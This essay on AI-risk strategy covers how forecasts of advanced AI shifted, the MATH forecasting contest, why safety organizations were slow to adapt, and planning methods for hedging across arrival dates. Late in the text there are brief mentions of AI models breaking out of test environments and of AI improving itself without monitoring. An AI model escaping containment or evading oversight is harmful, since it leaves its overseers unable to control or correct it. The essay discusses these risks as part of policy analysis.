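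The wording of the questions greatly affects the answers. In 2023, the median was 17 years away among people who gave years and 34 years away among people who gave probabilities. The gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations is even larger, at 69 years, although occupations consist of tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues could not explain that gap in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

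The 13-year shift is probably still real. Both groups in 2023 gave earlier dates than the combined result for 2022, and respondents from the added venues had similar opinions to the others. But the researchers had barely changed their expectations for particular tasks. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, their median dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 moved later. ChatGPT may have changed their general impression of AI more than their detailed predictions.

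Some of those detailed predictions now look too slow. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. In mid-2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) described dozens of theorems that AI had proved. Its author had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year, but was already reconsidering.

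### The contest on mathematics problems

A forecasting contest gave a clearer warning five months before ChatGPT's release. Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Karnofsky in 2016 and was by then a professor at Berkeley, ran it with his research group from August 2021. They asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that require written rather than multiple-choice answers.

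The best system scored 6.9% on MATH when the forecasting contest opened. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022, but *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported an actual score of 50.3%. The improvement was more than seven times the forecast improvement. Forecasters had predicted a score slightly above 50% for 2025, and even that had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly high.

The result came out on the day the forecasts were due to be scored. Had they been scored a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, they would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single date is an unreliable test of a forecast, but other results also suggested that people were underestimating language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, forecasters expected 57% and the best model scored about 68%. Robustness, however, improved somewhat more slowly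 than predicted on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attacks.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, so he looked at a separate forecast he had commissioned from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety had no such limits, but the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. He thought most machine learning researchers would have done worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far beyond what AI could do.

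Forecasters could still learn from the surprise. Steinhardt published his own predictions in July 2022, and the actual score a year later was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range. Forecasts on Metaculus did slightly better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) also judged that AI experts in another tournament had done better than superforecasters. He concluded that experts can forecast reasonably well when they write down numbers and have something to gain from being right, and that the opinions he had heard in hallways were much less reliable.

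The contest seems to have had little direct effect on the organizations' plans. In her revision five weeks after the first result, Cotra mentioned benchmark scores that had risen faster than forecasters expected, but only as one of her smaller reasons.

### Explanations for delay

The best-documented explanations are Berger's for Open Philanthropy's slow spending in 2024, which he attributed to too few qualified senior hires and disappointment with earlier grants. He published them in March 2025, soon after the events, and they are unflattering to his organization. But a staff shortage can't fully explain the slow spending, because staff time was still the main limit in 2026, when AI spending was on track to reach about six times its 2024 level. Spending sped up partly because Open Philanthropy required fewer approvals for each grant, a change it could presumably have made sooner.

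Disappointment made Open Philanthropy slow to notice that technical research had become more useful, whereas MIRI used its own poor results as a reason to stop. Disappointment can delay a change if an organization needs to do more of something, or hasten it if the organization needs to do less.

Other explanations depend mostly on opinion. *Big Picture AI Safety* collected the opinions of 17 experts, whom Euan McLean of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent one, and whether the field had made any big mistakes. He chose them for their seniority, for a variety of opinions and backgrounds, and partly for how easily he could reach them. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Many criticized MIRI, but nobody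 from MIRI was available to answer.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Not thinking independently enough | 4 |
| Neglecting the public and government policy | 3 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |

These numbers are minimums because not every subject came up in every interview. McLean's main themes do not include misjudging when advanced AI would arrive, even though he conducted the interviews in the year after ChatGPT's release.

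Deference to respected forecasters is a plausible cause of delay, but the evidence for it is thin. Ole Jorgensen, one of the four who wanted more independent thought, suspected that many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring". McLean names Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom as examples of the leaders people defer to. Anyone who deferred to Yudkowsky would have expected AGI fairly soon, so deference could just as easily have sped up a change of plan. Yudkowsky's own charge that Cotra's forecast controlled Open Philanthropy's grants links deference to delay more directly, but insiders dispute it.

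There is even less evidence for the claim that people kept short timelines confidential. A LessWrong commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get into but not that it was dangerous. If this was common, outsiders were planning with forecasts that some insiders privately doubted. But the account is one person's memory of an event whose details remain confidential, and MIRI had publicly announced its own shorter timelines in 2017.

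MIRI's secrecy about its research is well documented. Cotra criticized it in her interview because secret work gets little feedback from people with other perspectives. The lack of feedback may have made MIRI slower to recognize that the work was failing, though MIRI did not give this as a cause.

Evidence from the time, including Karnofsky's 2016 warning about publicity and the preamble to the 2023 extinction statement, strongly suggests that people worried about looking alarmist. McLean's interviewees disagreed about how much caution was sensible. Four thought some advocates put people off with extreme or strange views, while David Krueger, an academic AI researcher, thought the field was too afraid of sensational language.

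By 2023, speaking plainly had fewer drawbacks than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum that year by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI would not have predicted that level of interest at the start of the year. These events don't show that senators would have listened in 2016, before ChatGPT was released.

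Some of the delay in policy work probably had causes unrelated to forecasts or reputation. Jamie Bernardi, another interviewee, blamed a general mistrust of governments and too little faith that people could solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected that researchers preferred technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work. Both were guessing at other people's motives. Ben Cottier said the field should have had clearer arguments and better answers to objections ready before AI risk became a mainstream subject. It could have prepared those privately without risk of seeming alarmist.

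## Making plans that work whenever advanced AI arrives

Good arguments and answers to objections, prepared in private, would have been useful whether AI risk became a mainstream subject in 2018 or in 2030. Years before language models arrived, two researchers at FHI had looked for other work that would be useful across a range of dates. Toby Ord concluded in 2014 that the field should mostly build capacity and leave specific research until later. A year later, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that this put too little effort into preparing for the possibility that AI would come soon.

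### Ord's reasons for waiting and for starting early

According to Ord, the main reason to wait is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

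He also gave reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- **Course setting.** Correcting a mistaken direction helps more the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement.** People who train early, and organizations that become efficient early, have longer to benefit.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse.
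- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that must follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end doesn't speed it up much. Ord was least certain of this reason.

Experts in an FHI survey gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them gave 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on setting direction, training and growth, and more of the following decades on specific research. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether the risk was credible, attract academics or give a young movement something concrete to discuss.

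### Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for early AI

Ord's plan depended on people in later decades doing most of the research. If AI came early, those people would never get the chance, and the few already working would matter much more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the following 50 years.

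He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, and an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much on a problem that will get a tenth of the total effort. This gives

value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

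Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort each problem will receive before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at FHI gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. The product is 3.3, so by these estimates work for an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work for a later one, even though an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

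That formula leaves out Ord's point about growth. In another version, Cotton-Barratt assumed that all work attracts more work, so that effort on each problem grows exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. In this version, work for a later arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work for an early one.

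Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between these results. The inputs were very uncertain. The first formula gives 0.12 with the lowest estimates and 153 with the highest. He concluded only that both cases deserved attention and that the field was probably neglecting the early one.

Estimates at FHI soon shifted toward an earlier arrival. A ratio of 0.22 implies about an 18% chance of AI by 2035, ignoring the possibility that it takes more than 70 years. In Ord's 2017 exercise, the staff's median date was 2034, which implies roughly even odds of AI by 2035. With even odds, Cotton-Barratt's formulas give 15 and 3, and both results support preparing for an early arrival. The two years' estimates may have come from different people, but the case Ord had made at FHI for relying mainly on growth had become much weaker there.

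### How much weight early arrival deserves

Cotra's forecasts changed in a similar way. A project that would produce results only in 2036 had a 15% chance of arriving too late under her 2020 forecast and a 35% chance under her 2022 forecast.

Suppose, for illustration, that effort counts four times as much if AI comes early. On the 2020 numbers, the early cases contribute 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 and the late ones 0.85, so the early cases should get 0.60/1.45, or about 41%, of the weight. On the 2022 numbers, they should get 1.40/2.05, or about 68%.

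| How much more effort counts if AI comes early | Weight on early cases, 2020 forecast | Weight on early cases, 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No more | 15% | 35% |
| 2 times | 26% | 52% |
| 4 times | 41% | 68% |
| 10 times | 64% | 84% |

Under the 2020 forecast, early-arrival scenarios deserve half the weight in planning only if effort matters 5.7 times as much in them as in late-arrival scenarios. Under the 2022 forecast, that threshold falls to 1.9 times. A planner who thought early preparation was only moderately neglected would therefore have prioritized late arrival in 2020 and early arrival in 2022.

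The same numbers can be used to compare the 2036 project, which is useless if AI comes early, with a quick one that helps in either case. With a multiplier of four, the slow project had to do 1.7 times as much good as the quick one in the late cases to be the better choice in 2020, and 3.2 times as much in 2022. Some projects meet this requirement, although it is demanding.

The multiplier shrinks as more people prepare for an early arrival, so these weights should not be read as budget shares. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, and if today's work is equally relevant to both cases, extra work on the early case stops being more valuable once the total effort on each case is proportional to its probability. An early arrival with a 35% chance should then get 35% of the total effort. Because the total for a late arrival includes work done in later decades, people working now should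 favor the early case, but only until it reaches its share.

### Assumption-based planning

An organization can't tell from a weighted forecast when to change its plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for deciding this, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. The Army was planning up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends to a most likely future, which worked badly once the Soviet Union collapsed. RAND's researchers started instead with the assumptions behind the existing plan.

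1. List the assumptions. An important one would force significant changes in the plan if it proved false. In a later book of the same title, Dewar called such assumptions "load-bearing".
2. Find the vulnerable ones, meaning those that some plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
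4. Take shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true or, if its failure would be welcome, help break it.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organization for the failure. To find them, planners imagine a world in which the assumption has already failed and ask what they could do now to keep their options open.

Listing the assumptions can be useful in itself. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organization's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

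The oil company Shell used signposts when it was considering an expensive platform in the Troll gas field. The platform would be profitable only if gas prices held up, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet oil and gas to 35% of the market. Shell's planners asked who might lead a political opening in the Soviet Union, and their candidates included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Shell had a specific event to watch for, which is much easier to recognize than a general "thaw".

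Dewar and colleagues also warned planners not to dismiss unlikely failures too early. The Army had long assumed that it would keep a large force in Europe. Planners could think of several ways this assumption could fail, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat would not have seemed the most plausible.

The evidence that the method works is limited. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can prove a planning method's value in the short term, and that even following one plan for years would not prove it without a rival plan for comparison. They judged the method by whether planners found it useful.

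### Ord's plan as a test case

Ord's 2014 essay is a convenient plan to examine because it is short and gives its reasons. The table applies RAND's steps to four of the assumptions behind it.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Signpost | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is 25 to 35 years away | Known methods keep improving with more computation | The same experts, asked every year, move their dates closer by several years | Hedge: pay a small group to prepare for AI within ten years |
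| Recruits can move into technical work when the time comes | Training takes longer than the time left | Senior research jobs stay open for a year | Shape: train some recruits in machine learning from the start |
| The problem will come into focus well before it is urgent | Developers settle on a design only a few years before AI is dangerous | One design starts to win in several unrelated areas | Hedge: keep small teams working on the likeliest designs |
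| A larger movement will reduce the risk | Some people who hear the warnings decide to build AI themselves | A major donor or recruit starts an AI company | Shape: combine warnings with specific requests, such as money for safety research |

All four came under strain. Forecasters began to expect advanced AI sooner, Open Philanthropy struggled to hire senior technical staff, language models became the leading design only a few years before they became agents, and Elon Musk went from funding safety research to co-founding OpenAI within a year.

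Such a table is easy to write in 2026, so a fair test of each row is whether somebody could have written it in 2014. The row on timing passes because Ord added a note to his essay crediting Cotton-Barratt with the idea of early research as a hedge. The row on recruits passes because people already knew how long a doctorate takes. The row on growth passes only in part, because Ord worried that rapid growth could change a movement's values but did not mention recruits founding AI companies. A row predicting that text prediction would lead to AGI would clearly fail.

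Hindsight also distorts how people judge decisions. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the former Berkeley researcher praised Open Philanthropy for acting on a modest chance of AGI within two decades when the arguments for it were weak, calling this "a great call in hindsight". If progress had stalled in 2018, the same decision would look premature, though it would have been just as reasonable.

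The researcher also suggested avoiding actions that would do significant harm if a nearby possibility that is unlikely under the forecast turned out to be true. This rule doesn't rely on hindsight. Funding a small team to prepare for early AI easily passes, since it would waste only a little money if AI came late. Ending all long training programs would fail, because it could cause the later shortage of researchers that Chana Messinger feared.

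### Choosing signposts for AI

A signpost has to come early enough for the organization to respond. Suppose an organization needs two years to change course, about as long as Open Philanthropy took to speed up its spending. It wants to be ready before AI can complete a single task that would take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years. The signpost should therefore be a horizon of about 20 hours, which the best public models have already passed.

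Signposts can also give false alarms. RAND's researchers considered how the Army would know that the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and decided that a single peacekeeping mission would not be enough evidence. Planners would have to judge how many such cases, weighed against contrary evidence, made a clear signal.

AI forecasts need the same caution. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that full automation of AI research within three years was about half as likely as it had seemed that January. By early 2026, METR was measuring faster progress again. An organization that reorganized after each update would have changed direction twice in about a year.

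A plan also needs to specify what evidence would suggest that advanced AI will arrive later than expected. For example, an organization could decide in advance to restart longer projects if time horizons failed to double for a full year. Otherwise it will notice only the evidence that supports its latest change in strategy.

### The hedges organizations use now

Cotton-Barratt suggested in 2015 that the field might need separate efforts for early and late AI instead of one strategy for both. Coefficient Giving moved toward this in 2025 with its team for short timelines. But it announced no matching team for AI that comes after 2040, so nobody seems to have the job of arguing for projects that need fifteen years.

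Faster grant approval is the hedge that depends least on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. A funder that can act on new evidence in weeks instead of months can wait for clearer signs, and its grantees spend less time waiting whenever advanced AI arrives. But grants get weaker scrutiny because fewer people check each one. Coefficient Giving limits this partly by cutting review most for grants that are clearly good enough. It also expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones.

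Financial reserves have become less attractive to funders. Ord pointed out that money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much work after two or three decades. But saved money is wasted if AI arrives before anyone spends it. The chance of AI arriving between 2030 and 2036 averaged about 1.3% a year in Cotra's 2020 estimates and 4.4% in her 2022 estimates. A 3% investment return more than makes up for the smaller risk but not for the larger one.

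*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a 2022 model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also concluded that funders should probably be spending more. If new donors arrive as Coefficient Giving expects, they will supply much of the money for later years, which is another reason to spend existing money now. A research group has a better reason than a funder to hold a reserve, because a year or two of savings lets it drop a failing project without closing.

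### The case against overcorrecting

The argument for acting as if advanced AI will come soon had become popular by January 2025. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, posted that month, argued that OpenAI's reasoning models, the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap copy of the method, and Donald Trump's return to the presidency had made many existing plans obsolete. It recommended heavily discounting any plan that needed several years. Even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could justify making that scenario a top priority, because it would come before the others and preparing for it often takes little away from preparing for them.

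In March 2026, Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Ord's *Broad Timelines*. Ord thought governments and society were doing far too little to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, but he suspected that people already working on AI risk were betting on an early date, not just hedging against one. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away.

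Even forecasters known for predicting early dates are very uncertain. Ord divided Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term: a 28% chance that AI matching top experts arrives during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. By this forecast, a plan that assumes the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord was mainly concerned with long projects. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he gave transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. Founding a field, building an organization or rising through a government department can take longer than a book and achieve more. AI governance now has hundreds of practitioners, but when Ord met Allan Dafoe around 2016, he didn't know what Dafoe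 meant by the term.

The 80% figure depends on the forecast. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, so by his forecast the same book would keep less than half its value. Ord's calculation also left out the extra value of early work, which he discussed separately and thought could matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guessed that people whose best option took five to ten years would still find it the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, so the other half should switch, which is a large change.

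*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview from that summer, contains a stronger version of the argument. A five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but the loss matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. Such a project easily exceeds the threshold of 3.2 in the example above. However, few people have an option that good, and those who think they do may be overestimating it.

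Plans made for an early date can also depend too much on present conditions. Ord's example was US limits on selling advanced chips to China, which may help keep China behind if AI comes soon. But by 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. He also told Wiblin that a European AI project would be pointless if AGI were two years away but could be the most important option if it were ten years away.

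*The Game Board has been Flipped*, for example, urged safety advocates to build networks in the Trump administration and gave Democrats a 20% chance of winning the Senate in 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. But the essay had also warned against alienating the left and suggested that part of the safety community keep working with it.

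A movement can also lose credibility. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that too much work that assumed AI was coming soon could "look silly" if it didn't. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a prediction for that year, although it was intended as an illustration. Forecasters can reduce the damage by giving a range of dates, but most people treat a named year as a deadline.

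The harm from staff burnout is easier to illustrate than to measure. Suppose a researcher works 25% harder than a colleague but burns out and leaves after four years, having done five years' worth of work. The colleague catches up after five years. On Ord's forecast, there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then. Even if work counts four times as much when AI arrives early, which gives the early and late cases equal weight, the harder worker gains at most one year's work in the early cases and can lose many years' work in the late ones. Ord compared the situation to a race that might be "a sprint or a marathon".

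Ord wanted the field as a whole to hedge, but not every person in it. People with a good chance to achieve something now should take it, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up. Because the field needs both, funders and careers advisers have to keep track of the mix of short-term and long-term work. People may feel foolish if AI overtakes a project they have spent years on, but he argued that this would not prove they had chosen badly.

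### Whether institutions set the pace

Forecasts of AI capabilities may be the wrong basis for many plans. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI could transform society but expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that even transformative technologies such as electricity count as "normal".

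Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years, so they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They think some people stop short of that question by concluding that AI will change little, and many AI executives do so by expecting superintelligence to remove such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues founded a nonprofit in November 2026 to study such questions.

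They also call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a resilient hospital can keep treating patients while its computers are down. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning the leading developers' models will not be enough. Resilience suits an uncertain forecast well because a hospital's backup system is useful whether an attack comes in 2027 or 2045, and whether or not the attackers use AI.

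The best reply is that slow institutions delay AI's benefits more than its dangers. A new drug needs a trial, but a model can break out of a test environment or help a criminal write malware without anyone's approval. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones, and that each new technology causes a dangerous period until laws and customs adapt. If they are right, slow institutions make that period longer.

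AI companies are institutions too, but they face few of these obstacles and can use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this will soon lead to runaway progress, because AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. But an AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to write a good paper on its own, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

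Adoption isn't always slow, either. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) found that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of US critical infrastructure, faster than operators can protect against the risks. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that resilience is neglected, but counts against their view of how quickly AI is adopted.

Reforming institutions is slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes this point about Amodei's proposal to begin with transparency laws and add stricter rules once there is evidence for them. The article calls this gradual approach "dangerously naive" if powerful AI arrives within one or two years, as Amodei expected. The same objection applies to any resilience plan that waits for a clear need. Backup systems and emergency procedures take years to set up, so the chance of an early arrival is a reason to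 start on them now, beginning with the parts that can be ready within a year or two.

People with very different forecasts can agree on some of this work. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists measures that both camps could support, including keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, requiring developers to be transparent, conducting independent audits, building government capacity to track AI progress, and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring. The two camps would still disagree about how much of this has to be finished by 2028.
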